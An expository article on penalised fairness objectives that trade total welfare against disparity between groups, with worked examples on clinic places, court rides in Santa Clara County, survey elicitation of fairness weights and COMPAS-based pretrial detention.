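# Penalised fairness objectives: choosing decision rules that trade total welfare against parity between groups

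## The objective: welfare, disparity and the weight between them

A penalised fairness objective is a formula for choosing a decision rule when the decision maker cares about two things: how much good the rule does in total, and how differently it treats groups such as races or sexes. Economists use it to design social programmes, and computer scientists use it to train models that help to decide who gets a loan or goes free before trial. In its simplest form it reads

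U(d) = W(d) − λD(d)

Here d is the decision rule, a function that takes what the decision maker knows about a person and returns an action, or the probability of an action. "Treat everyone whose expected benefit exceeds 5" is a decision rule, and so is a lottery. W is the welfare functional, which gives each rule a number for the total good it does. D is the disparity, or gap, between protected groups. People in a protected group share a trait, and either the law restricts unequal treatment based on that trait or people consider such treatment suspect. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) lists race, colour, religion, gender, disability and family status as examples. The fairness weight λ is the amount of welfare the decision maker would give up to make the gap one unit smaller. The best rule is the one with the highest U, which depends only on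 welfare when λ is zero.

*Fair Policy Targeting* (Viviano and Bradic, 2020) uses a common choice of W. It multiplies each person's expected gain from treatment (the outcome with it minus the outcome without it) by the probability that the rule treats that person, then averages within each group. Weighting the group averages by the groups' shares of the population gives the utilitarian total, in which a unit of gain counts the same whoever receives it. This equal weighting is itself a value judgement, and *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2025) allows for others by putting an explicit weight on each person's utility and leaving the weights to a social planner. Economists mostly have to guess at what a society values. In *What is the general Welfare?*, Manski (2025) describes the welfare functions in his own work as "pragmatic", part conjecture about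 values, part evidence on preferences and part mathematical convenience.

Because W already counts all the good a rule does, subtracting a penalty only makes sense if parity matters in its own right. Manski cites three readings of the principle that like people deserve like treatment, taken from Atkinson and Stiglitz's 1980 textbook on public economics. The principle may simply follow from maximising welfare, it may be a separate principle of justice that has to be balanced against welfare, or it may restrict which policies a government can use at all. A penalty naturally expresses the second reading, and a fairness constraint, which fixes a limit on the gap however much welfare is lost, naturally expresses the third (the pretrial detention case shows how close the two are). *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare* (Liang and Lu, 2024) fits both into one template, an increasing function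 of expected welfare or accuracy minus a measure of unfairness. A constraint is then a penalty that becomes infinite as soon as a rule breaks the limit. People who prefer to build their dislike of inequality into W itself need no parity term. The case of two groups of patients takes up this approach.

### Four gaps

Most of the argument over D is about what to compare. Call the groups A and B, and let d = 1 mean that a person gets the treatment, loan or place. Four kinds of parity matter for the cases that follow:

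- Demographic parity, also called statistical parity: P(d = 1 | A) = P(d = 1 | B)
- Equalised odds: P(d = 1 | A, Y = y) = P(d = 1 | B, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1
- Equal spending: E[c(x, d) | A] = E[c(x, d) | B]
- Equal group welfare: E[gain × d | A] = E[gain × d | B]

In each line the disparity is the difference between the two sides, usually taken as an absolute value. Demographic parity requires the same rate of treatment in both groups. Equalised odds also depends on an outcome Y, such as whether a borrower would repay. It requires the two groups to have equal rates of treatment among people with Y = 1 (the true positive rate) and among those with Y = 0 (the false positive rate), so it yields two gaps. In the spending formula, the function c is the cost of taking action d for a person with characteristics x.

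Economists tend to compare group welfare. Viviano and Bradic do so, as does *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026), a paper on environmental policy. Its outcomes are harms, so a lower "welfare" is better, but the formula for the gap between groups is the same.

With more than two groups, there are many pairs to compare. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2024) instead compares each group with the whole population and adds up the absolute differences, each weighted by its own λ. For two groups that share one λ, this sum equals λ times the absolute gap between them, whatever their sizes.

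### A hundred places

To illustrate the formula, suppose a clinic has 100 places on a programme and knows how much each person would gain from one. Groups A and B each have 100 people who could use a place. In group A, 70 people would gain 10 units of welfare and 30 would gain 6. In group B, 30 would gain 10, another 10 would gain 8, and 60 would gain 4.

Exactly 100 people would gain 10, so the efficient rule gives each of them a place. Group A gets 70 places and group B gets 30, for a total welfare of 1000. The treatment rates are 0.70 and 0.30, a gap of 0.40.

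To narrow the gap, the clinic has to take a place from someone in A who would gain 10 and give it to the next person in B. Each move lowers A's rate by 0.01 and raises B's by the same amount, so the gap shrinks by 0.02. In the first ten moves, the person in B gains 8, so each move lowers total welfare by 2. After that, the people left in B would gain only 4, so each move lowers it by 6. After ten moves, the split is 60/40, with welfare of 980 and a gap of 0.20. After twenty, it is 50/50, with welfare of 920 and no gap. Plotting welfare against the gap for these rules gives the frontier, which is the highest welfare available at each level of disparity.

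If the clinic now subtracts λ times the absolute gap from total welfare, each move reduces the penalty by 0.02λ. The first ten moves are therefore worth making once 0.02λ exceeds 2, which happens when λ passes 100, and the next ten once λ passes 300. Between those values, the 60/40 split is best. At λ = 200, for instance, it scores 980 − 40 = 940, while the efficient rule scores 1000 − 80 = 920 and the even split also scores 920. A director who wanted a gap of 0.10 could not single it out by adjusting λ, because the best gap drops from 0.20 to 0 as λ passes 300. At exactly 300, every split from 60/40 to 50/50 ties.

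The absolute value stops the objective from rewarding a gap in favour of the disadvantaged group. Viviano and Bradic define their gaps with a sign, as the advantaged group minus the disadvantaged one, and note that a policymaker may drop the sign to treat the groups symmetrically. If the clinic kept the sign and set λ a little above 300, it would keep moving places to group B after reaching parity. Group B would still have 50 untreated people who would gain 4 each, and each further move would lower total welfare by 6 but reduce the penalty by slightly more than 6. All 100 places would end up in B, for a total welfare of 620.

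### Absolute and squared penalties

Many authors square the gap instead, which makes the penalty λD². A small reduction in the gap then lowers the penalty by about 2λD per unit of gap, so the incentive to narrow the gap is strong when it is wide and weakens as it closes.

If the clinic allocates places by lottery, the treatment rates can take any value between 0 and 1. Narrowing the gap then lowers welfare by 100 units per unit of gap until the gap reaches 0.20, and by 300 per unit from there to zero. The clinic narrows the gap as long as the marginal penalty, 2λD, exceeds the welfare lost per unit. The gap starts to narrow at λ = 125 and reaches 0.20 at λ = 250. It stays there until λ = 750, because narrowing it further loses three times as much welfare per unit, and from then on it is 150/λ. At λ = 1500 the rule chooses the 55/45 split that the absolute penalty skips, with a gap of 0.10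 and welfare of 950.

But 150/λ is never zero. However large the weight, the last sliver of gap carries almost no penalty and still costs 300 per unit to remove. (If the clinic can only move whole people, there is a last step after all. Going from a gap of 0.02 to none saves 0.0004λ and costs 6, so the clinic takes it once λ exceeds 15,000.)

This contrast holds in general. Zhou and Lange (2011) explain in *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* that a squared penalty satisfies a constraint exactly only in the limit as its weight goes to infinity, whereas an absolute penalty does so at a finite weight. For convex problems, any weight above the largest Lagrange multiplier is enough for the absolute penalty. That multiplier is the rate at which the objective improves when the constraint is loosened slightly, and for the clinic at parity it is 300.

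Squaring the gap between groups treats large gaps as disproportionately bad and very small ones as hardly mattering. That is a moral view, even though people often choose squaring for technical convenience. Someone who thinks that any gap at all is a wrong should not square it.

### The same places under other measures

So far D has been the gap in treatment rates. The table also gives two other measures for the same four splits, with Y = 1 for a person who would gain the full 10.

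| Places for A / B | Total welfare | Gap in treatment rates | Gap in true positive rates (the false positive gap is the same size) | Gap in welfare per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 1000 | 0.40 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 60 / 40 | 980 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 2.2 |
| 55 / 45 | 950 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 1.5 |
| 50 / 50 | 920 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.8 |

The efficient rule satisfies equalised odds perfectly, because in both groups it treats everyone with Y = 1 and nobody else. Every move towards equal treatment rates makes the error rates less equal. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it rules out even a perfect predictor when the outcome is more common in one group. They add that it allows a lender to accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, provided the percentages match. The even split has the second problem to a small degree, since it leaves out twenty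 people in A who would each gain 10 and treats ten people in B who each gain 4.

That objection seems strong if the gains are simply facts about people. It is weaker if B's gains are lower because of how B was treated, such as years of poorer care that left its members less able to benefit. Equalised odds takes Y as given, so it cannot account for that treatment.

With a 50/50 split, average welfare is still 5.0 in A and only 4.2 in B. To equalise it, the clinic would have to move past an equal split to roughly 44 places for A and 56 for B, which would give B the higher treatment rate and bring total welfare to about 886. Manski notes that in medicine generally, when a treatment works better in some groups than in others, equal treatment rates produce unequal health. He cites a parallel result by Dominitz on police searches for drugs. If crime rates differ between races, no policy can equalise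 both the rate at which the police detain the innocent and the rate at which they catch the guilty.

Equal spending coincides with equal treatment rates when every place costs the same. If a place cost twice as much for someone in B, equal spending would give A two places for every one given to B, and the efficient rule would already be close to equal spending. Treating nobody is the only rule that closes all four gaps at once whatever the costs and gains. It is an extreme form of levelling down, the subject of the student awards case.

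### Loss in place of welfare

In machine learning the objective usually appears upside down. Training a model means minimising a loss, a number for how far its predictions miss the recorded outcomes, so researchers add the disparity where a welfare economist would subtract it:

minimise loss + λ × disparity

Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, train models of reoffending and motor insurance claims this way. The added term is called the fairness penalty, or regulariser. For predictions on a continuous scale, their version of demographic parity requires the whole distribution to be the same in every group. This is stricter than requiring equal averages, because groups with the same mean can still have different distributions.

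A model's accuracy is a poor measure of the good it does, except under conditions that rarely hold together. According to Rosenfeld and Xu, accuracy is a welfare function if people benefit simply from being predicted correctly, they all benefit equally, "correct" and "incorrect" are the only outcomes that matter, the prediction is itself the decision, and everyone has the same weight. Their example is a school that gives extra help to students before a graduation exam. A model that accurately predicts which students the help will work for doesn't account for how much passing would be worth to each of them.

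Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, show that maximising the decision maker's utility reduces to maximising accuracy when the stakes are symmetric, meaning that both kinds of correct decision are equally valuable and both kinds of error equally bad. Loans clearly don't meet this condition. If a lender earns 1 on a loan that is repaid and loses 4 on one that goes bad, their formula implies lending only when the probability of repayment is at least 0.8, whereas the most accurate classifier uses a cut-off of 0.5. Using German credit data, Gupta and colleagues took the rules with the best combinations of accuracy and equal true positive rates and rescored them by the utilities of the lender and borrowers. These rules covered only a small part of the achievable outcomes, and often an inferior part.

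*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) reports a field experiment that sent more than 53,000 college students reminders to renew their financial aid applications. In one year, reminding everyone raised early filing by 6.4 percentage points, from a baseline of 37%. Targeting reminders at the students predicted to be least likely to file turned out to be detrimental. The students worth reminding were those with an intermediate predicted likelihood of filing. Even an accurate forecast of who will not file can select the wrong people, because W depends on what the reminder changes.

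The frontier of accuracy against disparity that most machine learning papers plot therefore shows how many more prediction errors come with greater parity. Whether it also shows how much welfare people lose depends on the conditions above.

### What λ is measured in

λ is a price, and its unit is welfare per unit of gap. The clinic's thresholds of 100 and 300 depend on adding up welfare over 200 people and writing the gap as a fraction. With the gap in percentage points, the same thresholds are 1 and 3. With welfare averaged over the 200 people instead, they are 0.5 and 1.5, and with both changes 0.005 and 0.015. Nobody gains or loses a place through any of this. A weight on the squared gap has a different unit again, so the 1500 that gives the 55/45 split is not "five times as fair" as 300 on the absolute gap, which is already enough to reach the brink of parity.

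Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that the overall scale of their value function is arbitrary. Doubling it along with every λ therefore leaves the best rule unchanged, so a weight means something only when the scales of welfare and disparity are both stated. λ = 200 is hard to interpret by itself, but a clinic's board could debate whether to give up 2 units of welfare, a fifth of what a place does for those who gain most, to narrow the gap by one percentage point.

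The two terms are harder to compare in prediction, because neither a training loss nor a statistical measure of dependence comes in units used outside the field. Lee and colleagues warn that the scale of their penalty varies between datasets. They suggest searching for λ around the ratio of the unpenalised model's loss to its penalty, so that the two terms start out at a similar size. This ratio is only a starting point. For the clinic, the equivalent would be 1000/0.40 = 2500, more than eight times the weight at which the absolute penalty closes the gap. They call the final choice "fully exogenous", meaning that it cannot be determined from the data. *Decision-centric fairness* (2025) similarly holds that λ often cannot be tuned objectively, and its experiments compare the trade-offs at twenty values from 0 to 0.95.

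Even that sweep assumes that a small change in λ has a tolerable effect. In the loan-default experiments of *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026), the penalty was the squared gap between groups in the model's average score. Slightly larger values of λ often made the model predict default for every applicant or for none, and replacing the square with an absolute value did not fix this. Either prediction makes the gap in decisions zero but is useless to a lender. The researchers stopped looking for a good value on that dataset and kept only a version with λ fixed at 1000. The clinic knew everyone's gain, so it could work out in advance where its rule would jump, but a lender who has to learn from past defaults can find the jumps only by trying different values of λ.

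## Rides to court in Santa Clara County: a rule built from stated preferences

In the example above, the clinic knew what each person would gain, and we could vary the weight λ freely. A real agency has to estimate the gains and choose λ. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues propose estimating the gains by experiment and setting the weight by asking people with a stake in the programme. Their worked example is free rides to court in Santa Clara County, California.

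The county's Public Defender Office represents tens of thousands of people who cannot afford a lawyer. When a client misses a court date, the judge often issues a bench warrant, which can lead to an arrest the next time the client meets the police, and then to weeks or months in jail. Some clients miss court because they have no good way to get there, so paying for rides could keep people out of jail. The paper uses real case records to study a hypothetical ride programme.

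If there isn't enough money to give every client a ride, the natural method is to estimate how much a ride would raise each client's chance of attending, divide by the price of the ride, and work down the list until the money runs out. This buys the most court appearances for the budget, but it favours people who live near the courthouse. At $5 a mile in each direction, a round trip costs $10 for a client one mile away and $100 for a client ten miles away, whose chance of attending would have to rise ten times as much for the two to rank equally. The county is segregated by race, and its Vietnamese residents, one of its largest ethnic minorities, tend to live farther from the courthouse than White residents.

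To measure the effect, the researchers used 65,193 court dates from January 2017 to December 2023, each a client's first after arraignment (the hearing at which the court reads out the charges). They fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to the dates up to 2020. The model uses age, race, the seriousness of the charge, past attendance, the timing of the hearing and the distance to court to predict whether a client will attend without help. They then applied it to the clients with dates from 2021 onwards. With a budget of $50,000 a year, ranking clients by benefit per dollar results in spending of $6.86 per White client and $4.54 per Vietnamese client.

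These figures assume that every client who gets a ride attends. The benefit of a ride is then the predicted chance of missing court without one, so the method ranks people by risk per dollar. In the experiment with student aid reminders, the students least likely to file were the wrong ones to remind, so ranking by risk could also send rides to the wrong people. An earlier version of the paper by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also cites a trial of rides to medical appointments as a sign that untargeted rides may not raise average attendance. So nobody knows how many appearances this programme would gain.

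### The utility function, term by term

The researchers' utility function is the penalised objective with a budget attached:

U(d) = E[r(x, d, Y)] − Σ λ_g |E[c(x, d) | g] − E[c(x, d)]|, subject to E[c(x, d)] ≤ b

The first term is the expected reward per client. In the simplest version, r is 1 if the client attends court and 0 otherwise. The paper also gives a richer version, r = (a + pY)(1 + qF), where a is 1 for a client who gets a ride, Y is 1 for a client who attends, F is 1 for a client in frequent contact with the police, and p and q are positive constants. In this version, a ride has some value even to a client who would have attended anyway, and attendance is worth p times as much as the ride. Both count for more when the client is in frequent contact with the police, because an open warrant is then more likely to end in jail.

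The second term is the weighted sum of each group's distance from the population average, measured here in spending. A client can belong to several groups at once, such as a race and a gender. The general version allows several kinds of gap, such as gaps in spending and in attendance, each with its own set of weights. The budget b is the most the agency can spend per client on average.

Equalising spending is slightly odd here because rides for Vietnamese clients cost more, so equal spending buys them fewer rides. If the budget covered everyone, the office would spend more on Vietnamese clients than on White ones, and the objective would penalise that difference as unfair. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that comparing spending may make no sense once everyone gets a ride. They also note that US law often forbids an agency to use race to divide a limited resource, so it might have to equalise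 across neighbourhoods or income groups instead.

### Turning absolute values into a linear program

Finding the best rule means searching over every way of assigning rides to clients. If this search can be written as a linear program, standard software can solve it in seconds, even when the problem is large. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of the unknowns, subject to limits on other weighted sums of them.

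Most of the utility function already has this form. Sort the clients into a finite number of types, and let v(x, k) be the probability that the rule gives action k to a client of type x. The probabilities for each type are non-negative and sum to one. Expected reward, total spending and spending on each group are all weighted sums of these probabilities. Only the absolute values are not linear, and a standard trick removes them. For each group, add an extra unknown w_g, called a slack variable, and solve:

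maximise E[r(x, d, Y)] − Σ λ_g w_g, subject to −w_g ≤ gap_g ≤ w_g

where gap_g is average spending on group g minus average spending overall, with its sign kept, and the budget limit stays as before. Suppose spending on Vietnamese clients is $0.80 below the average. The restriction then forces w_g to be at least 0.80. Since every extra unit of w_g lowers the objective by λ_g, the best solution never sets it any higher, so it ends up at exactly 0.80, the absolute value of the gap. The same happens if the gap is $0.80 in the other direction. (The trick depends on λ_g being positive. If the agency wanted to reward gaps, the software would raise w_g without limit.)

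With 1,000 types of client, ten groups and five possible actions, the researchers' software takes one or two seconds. Squaring the gaps would give a quadratic program, which is harder to solve, so the choice of absolute values here is partly a matter of convenience. The researchers also prove that without any restriction on the form of the utility function, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently.

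When the only choice is between a ride and nothing, and each client belongs to one group, the optimal rule is to give a ride to everyone whose benefit per dollar exceeds a cut-off set for their group. With three actions, choosing by benefit per dollar can fail. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give an example with an average budget of $1 per client, in which a tenth of clients respond strongly to help and the rest barely do. Everyone attends 10% of the time without help. A $1 measure raises attendance to 30% for the responsive clients and 12% for the others, and a $10 measure raises it to 60% and 20%. The $1 measure has the higher benefit per dollar for both types, but giving it to everyone yields an average attendance of 13.8%, while spending the whole budget on the $10 measure for the responsive tenth yields 15%. Solving the problem as a linear program finds the second plan automatically.

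### The frontier, and a policymaker who likes the middle

To show the trade-off more clearly, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues invented a population of 5,000 Black and 5,000 White clients. Each has a 75% chance of attending court without a ride and is certain to attend with one, and Black clients live farther away on average. The budget is again $50,000, or $5 per client. To trace the frontier, they calculated the largest number of extra appearances a plan could achieve at each possible level of spending on Black clients. Then they imagined a policymaker who prefers a plan on the frontier between the one with the most appearances and the one with equal spending, and compared two popular fairness rules with that preferred plan.

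The first rule, equal spending, gives up more appearances than this policymaker thinks parity is worth. The second requires equal false negative rates, where a false negative is a client who would attend court only with a ride but doesn't get one. Every client in this population has the same 25% chance of needing a ride, whatever the distance, so equal false negative rates mean giving rides to the same share of each group. Black clients' rides cost more, so this requires spending more on them than on White clients.

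Suppose, for simplicity, that every White client's round trip costs $20, every Black client's costs $30, and each ride adds a quarter of an appearance.

| Plan | Rides for White / Black clients | Spending per White / Black client | Extra appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most appearances | 2,500 / 0 | $10 / $0 | 625 |
| Equal spending | 1,250 / 833 | $5 / $5 | 521 |
| Equal false negative rates | 1,000 / 1,000 | $4 / $6 | 500 |

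(In the researchers' population, distances vary within each group, so even the plan with the most appearances gives rides to Black clients who live nearby.)

If the policymaker cares about appearances and the spending gap, no λ makes the last plan the best one, because equal spending has more appearances and no gap. Equal spending differs from the preferred point only because the researchers chose a different point. Under their utility function, exactly equal spending is optimal for every λ above a certain value, just as an even split was optimal for the clinic for every λ above 300. A policymaker with such a λ loses nothing by adopting equal spending as a rule. The example shows that a fixed rule can be wrong for somebody, but whether it is wrong for a given county depends on what its people want.

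The frontier also covers only the plans the researchers considered. They point out that having judges issue fewer bench warrants, perhaps alongside text message reminders, might reduce jail time more simply than any allocation of rides.

### Asking people for the weight

Few people could say how many court appearances they would trade for a dollar less disparity. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues therefore suggest showing stakeholders what several policies would achieve, asking which one they prefer, and searching for the weights that reproduce their answers.

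They tested the first step on 297 Americans, recruited through the survey platform Prolific to resemble the US adult population in sex, age and ethnicity. Respondents read about the rides and the invented population, then picked one of five plans from the frontier. Some saw the plans in ascending order and others in descending order, so that the order would not bias everyone the same way. The vast majority chose to give up some court appearances in order to spend more on Black clients. The average Democrat and the average Republican both wanted roughly equal spending on the two groups, but answers varied widely within each party.

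This measures λ only coarsely. Option B had the most appearances, and the next option, C, had equal spending. Choosing C over B shows only that the person thinks closing the whole gap is worth the total loss in appearances. Respondents could not choose a point between the two, where the researchers had put their imagined policymaker. People who chose a plan beyond C don't fit the utility function at any λ, because past equal spending there are fewer appearances and the gap opens up again. In an earlier round that asked 136 respondents about shares of rides, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that some went past parity, Democrats more often than Republicans. The method could accommodate such people by penalising distance from some other target, but then somebody has to elicit the target as well as the weight.

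*Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* (Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger survey, about the real advertising budget of GetCalFresh. This service, run by the non-profit Code for America, helps Californians apply for food benefits. It finds applicants through Google advertisements, and in San Diego County it pays more for each Spanish-speaking applicant than for each English-speaking one. About 23% of the county's adults in poverty mainly speak Spanish, but Spanish speakers made up only about 7% of the applicants brought in by the default advertising budget.

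After attention and comprehension checks, 1,532 Democrats and Republicans remained in the survey. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of five cost ratios. Two ratios came from advertising experiments, in which reaching one Spanish speaker cost as much as reaching three or six English speakers, and the other three were invented for comparison. Respondents compared six ways of dividing the budget, in all 15 possible pairs. An estimated 26% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans liked the most efficient division best at the three-to-one ratio, as did 27% and 48% at the six-to-one ratio. So a majority in both parties would accept fewer applicants overall in order to reach more Spanish speakers, although the parties differ by about 20 percentage points, unlike in the ride survey. GetCalFresh has since moved its advertising budget roughly to the 23% benchmark.

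Koenecke and colleagues tested whether people who choose the efficient division simply favour English speakers. When English speakers cost more to reach, Republicans were still the group most likely to maximise the number of English speakers given rides, though most Republicans did not. Some of the apparent preference for efficiency is therefore a preference for English speakers, and a λ inferred from it would be too low.

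### Do people trade at a price?

The two observed ratios can be used to test whether respondents have a fixed λ, though the researchers do not emphasise this. Someone with a fixed λ favours parity when it means giving up little total welfare and stops when it means giving up too much. If such people were common, doubling the ratio from three English speakers to six should have moved a good number of them to the efficient division, but it moved the totals by only one or two points. Either hardly anyone has a λ that would make them switch between those two ratios, or many respondents were not weighing the trade-off at all. The second seems likelier, because among Democrats the division closest to 23% won the most comparisons at both ratios, as one would expect from people who think 23% is the right answer.

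The wording of the question affected answers more than the price did. Koenecke and colleagues also asked respondents whether they would rather recruit one Spanish speaker or several English speakers (three or six, depending on the version). Majorities in both parties now chose the English speakers. The reversal may be partly due to the numbers. By the paper's counts for the six-to-one setting, moving the whole budget from English to Spanish advertisements loses 29 English speakers a day and gains 10 Spanish speakers, which is nearer three to one. But the question also omits the group shares, which parity is based on. An agency would conclude that the public wants efficiency if it inferred λ from this question, and the opposite if it used the 15 comparisons.

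Many respondents also picked divisions in the middle of the range. Koenecke and colleagues take this as evidence against fixed values per applicant, which would always lead to an extreme. An absolute penalty can explain a choice of exact parity. But when each step towards parity gives up the same amount of welfare, a squared penalty is needed to explain stopping partway, as with the clinic's 55/45 split.

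Preferences also change with the setting. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), participants choosing between fairness and accuracy favoured the most accurate option in every scenario except hiring. A weight from one programme is therefore a poor guide to the weight for another.

### Whose weight, and whether one is enough

None of these surveys drew its sample from the people the decisions affect. The ride survey asked the general public about Black and White clients in an invented county, and not the Vietnamese clients of the Public Defender Office. Koenecke and colleagues say they lacked the resources to translate their survey into Spanish or to target people on food benefits. This could matter a good deal. In a 2025 working paper, Dong and co-authors asked 3,249 people in the US and the UK about using AI to decide welfare claims faster but less accurately. Claimants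 were less willing than other people to accept this trade-off, and non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants would be. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) reports that people's political views and personal experience of the system affect which information they think an algorithm may fairly use in bail decisions.

Even when the right people are asked, someone has to combine their answers. Suppose the clinic's board has three members, who put weights of 0, 50 and 700 on the absolute gap. Adding up their utilities gives the same result as using the average weight, 250, which leads to the 60/40 split. None of them would choose that split, since the first two prefer 70/30 and the third prefers 50/50. A majority vote would follow the middle member and choose 70/30. The data can't settle which procedure is right, and reporting that "the average respondent"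 wants parity already assumes one of them.

*Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) makes a theoretical case for a weighted sum within a single person's preferences, using a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. He showed that if a society and its members all have preferences that obey the usual axioms of expected utility, and the society never goes against its members when they agree, then its utility is a weighted sum of theirs. Replacing the members with measures of accuracy and fairness gives the penalised form. The theorem does not determine the weights or how fast the harm of a gap grows with its size, and it does not help a board whose members disagree about which gap to measure. *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025) handles that disagreement by fitting one set of "social" weights on three fairness measures to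 75 people's ratings of a tool for placing donor kidneys. The resulting weights are a usable compromise between the raters but do not show how much they disagreed.

### Learning what a ride does

Suppose the county has settled on its weights but has never offered rides. It needs an experiment to find out who benefits, and one might expect a fairness penalty to make the experiment larger. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues prove that their guarantee on its size doesn't change. If the county tries each action equally often on each type of client, it comes within ε of the best possible utility, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of observations reaches

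n = (16σ²|X||A| / ε²) × ln(4|X||A| / δ) × ln(2|X| / δ)

where |X| is the number of types, |A| the number of actions and σ a measure of the noise in outcomes. λ appears nowhere. The spending gap under any given rule follows from the prices of rides and the make-up of the population, both of which the county is assumed to know. The penalty is therefore the same in the true utility and the estimated one, and it cancels when the two are compared. Only errors about the benefit of rides remain. This would fail for a penalty on a gap in attendance, which the county would have to estimate too.

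The formula gives a conservative sample size, about 26 million observations for 100 types, two actions, a yes-or-no outcome, and ε and δ both at 0.05. The researchers did not try to tighten the bound. If benefits are a linear function of d known features of the client and action, the number of observations required grows with d² instead of with the number of types.

A fixed experiment also keeps giving rides to people who turn out not to need them. A contextual bandit instead adjusts its choices as results come in. For each new client, it re-estimates the benefits using data from all previous clients, solves the linear program again, and acts on the solution. The researchers tested three versions. The ε-greedy version usually follows the current best rule but occasionally acts at random. Thompson sampling draws its estimates at random from the range consistent with the data so far. The upper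 confidence bound method (UCB) uses optimistic estimates, so it tries actions whose benefits are still uncertain.

Each of 2,000 simulations had 1,000 White and Vietnamese clients and a $5,000 budget, and each client could be given rides, a transit voucher or nothing. Thompson sampling and UCB lost much less utility during the learning phase than random assignment did, and they also ended up with better rules. ε-greedy was slower to find a good rule. Random assignment with fewer rides saved money and produced rules similar in quality to those from costlier random assignment, but no version that cost less than UCB matched UCB's utility during learning.

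The penalty reduced the shortfall in spending on Vietnamese clients, relative to the $5 average, by about a dollar:

| Method | Shortfall with penalty | Shortfall without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | $2.21 | $3.36 |
| Thompson sampling | $1.21 | $2.19 |
| ε-greedy | $1.29 | $2.38 |

UCB with the penalty left about the same shortfall as Thompson sampling without it. A county that debated λ at length but let its contractor choose the algorithm could lose as much parity from the contractor's choice as it gained from setting λ.

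The researchers chose the weight in these simulations to produce a balance between appearances and parity, rather than deriving it from the survey. The published paper gives two values for it, 0.0006 in the set-up and 0.004 beside the spending figures. At 0.004, a $1 gap between the groups counts as much as 4 missed appearances per 1,000 clients, and at 0.0006 it counts as much as 0.6. The spending figures were probably produced with 0.004, because they match to the cent those in the earlier version, whose main text used that value.

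In that earlier version, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also changed the attendance rates to sharpen the trade-off. About 90% of clients in the county's records attended court. For the simulation, they lowered this to about 51% overall and 71% for Vietnamese clients, partly to resemble places such as New York City, where the rate was about 60%. With attendance at 90%, even a ride that guaranteed attendance could raise the average client's chance of attending by only 10 percentage points.

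## Pretrial detention in Broward County: how a penalty moves the decision threshold

When the only choice was whether to offer a ride to court, the best penalised rule had a separate cut-off for each group. Pretrial detention is a simple example of where such cut-offs come from and how far λ moves them. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to hold the defendant until trial, and many judges consult an algorithm that estimates the risk of a new crime. One such algorithm, COMPAS, scores defendants from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as risky more than twice as often as White defendants.

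In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) asked how much public safety a county would lose by removing such disparities. They treated parity as a constraint, but the penalised version follows directly from their results.

### The utility of detention

Let Y = 1 for a defendant who would commit a violent crime if released, and let p(x) be the probability of this given everything the court knows about the defendant. Corbett-Davies and colleagues define the "immediate utility" of a rule as

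u(d) = E[Y × d(x)] − c × E[d(x)] = E[d(x) × (p(x) − c)]

The first term counts the violent crimes that detention prevents, and the second counts the people detained. The constant c is the harm of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes. If c is 0.2, detaining five people is as bad as one violent crime. The formula treats all violent crimes as equally bad and detention as equally harmful to everyone, and it leaves out long-term effects. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) expresses the same objective in terms of errors, weighting each needless detention by c and each release that ends in a crime by 1 − c.

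Detaining a defendant with risk p adds p − c to the utility. The best unconstrained rule therefore detains exactly those defendants whose risk exceeds c, whatever their race.

If the county must detain the same share of defendants in each group, then for any given share it does best by detaining the riskiest defendants in each. If risk is distributed differently in the two groups, this requires a different risk threshold for each group. The same reasoning applies if the county requires equal rates only among defendants with similar criminal records.

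The argument for equal false positive rates (here, equal detention rates among people who would not have committed a violent crime) is slightly longer. Suppose a rule detains ten Black defendants with a 10% risk and releases fifteen with a 40% risk. Swapping them frees nine people who would not have committed a violent crime and detains nine others (60% of fifteen), so the false positive rate stays the same. The county now prevents six crimes instead of one, but detains five more people. Utility rises by 5 − 5c, which is positive because c is below 1. Any rule that detains a less risky person while releasing a riskier one from the same group can be improved by a similar swap, so the best rule is again a threshold for each group.

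### What parity cost in Broward County

To estimate the loss, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used ProPublica's data on 3,377 Black and White defendants. They set Y = 1 for anyone arrested for a violent crime within two years. Their own risk model, which left out race, had a 0.75 chance of scoring a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender, compared with 0.73 for COMPAS. Every rule they compared detained 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS classed as medium or high risk.

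With a single cut-off, the county would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of White ones. Among people who did not go on to a violent arrest, it would detain 32% of Black and 14% of White defendants. Removing these gaps had the following estimated costs:

| Parity condition | Detainees whom a single cut-off would release | Rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
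| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates at each level of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The last condition gives up the least welfare because it lets the county detain more people from a group with more prior convictions. If the county accepted every variable in the model as legitimate grounds for detention, the condition would impose no constraint.

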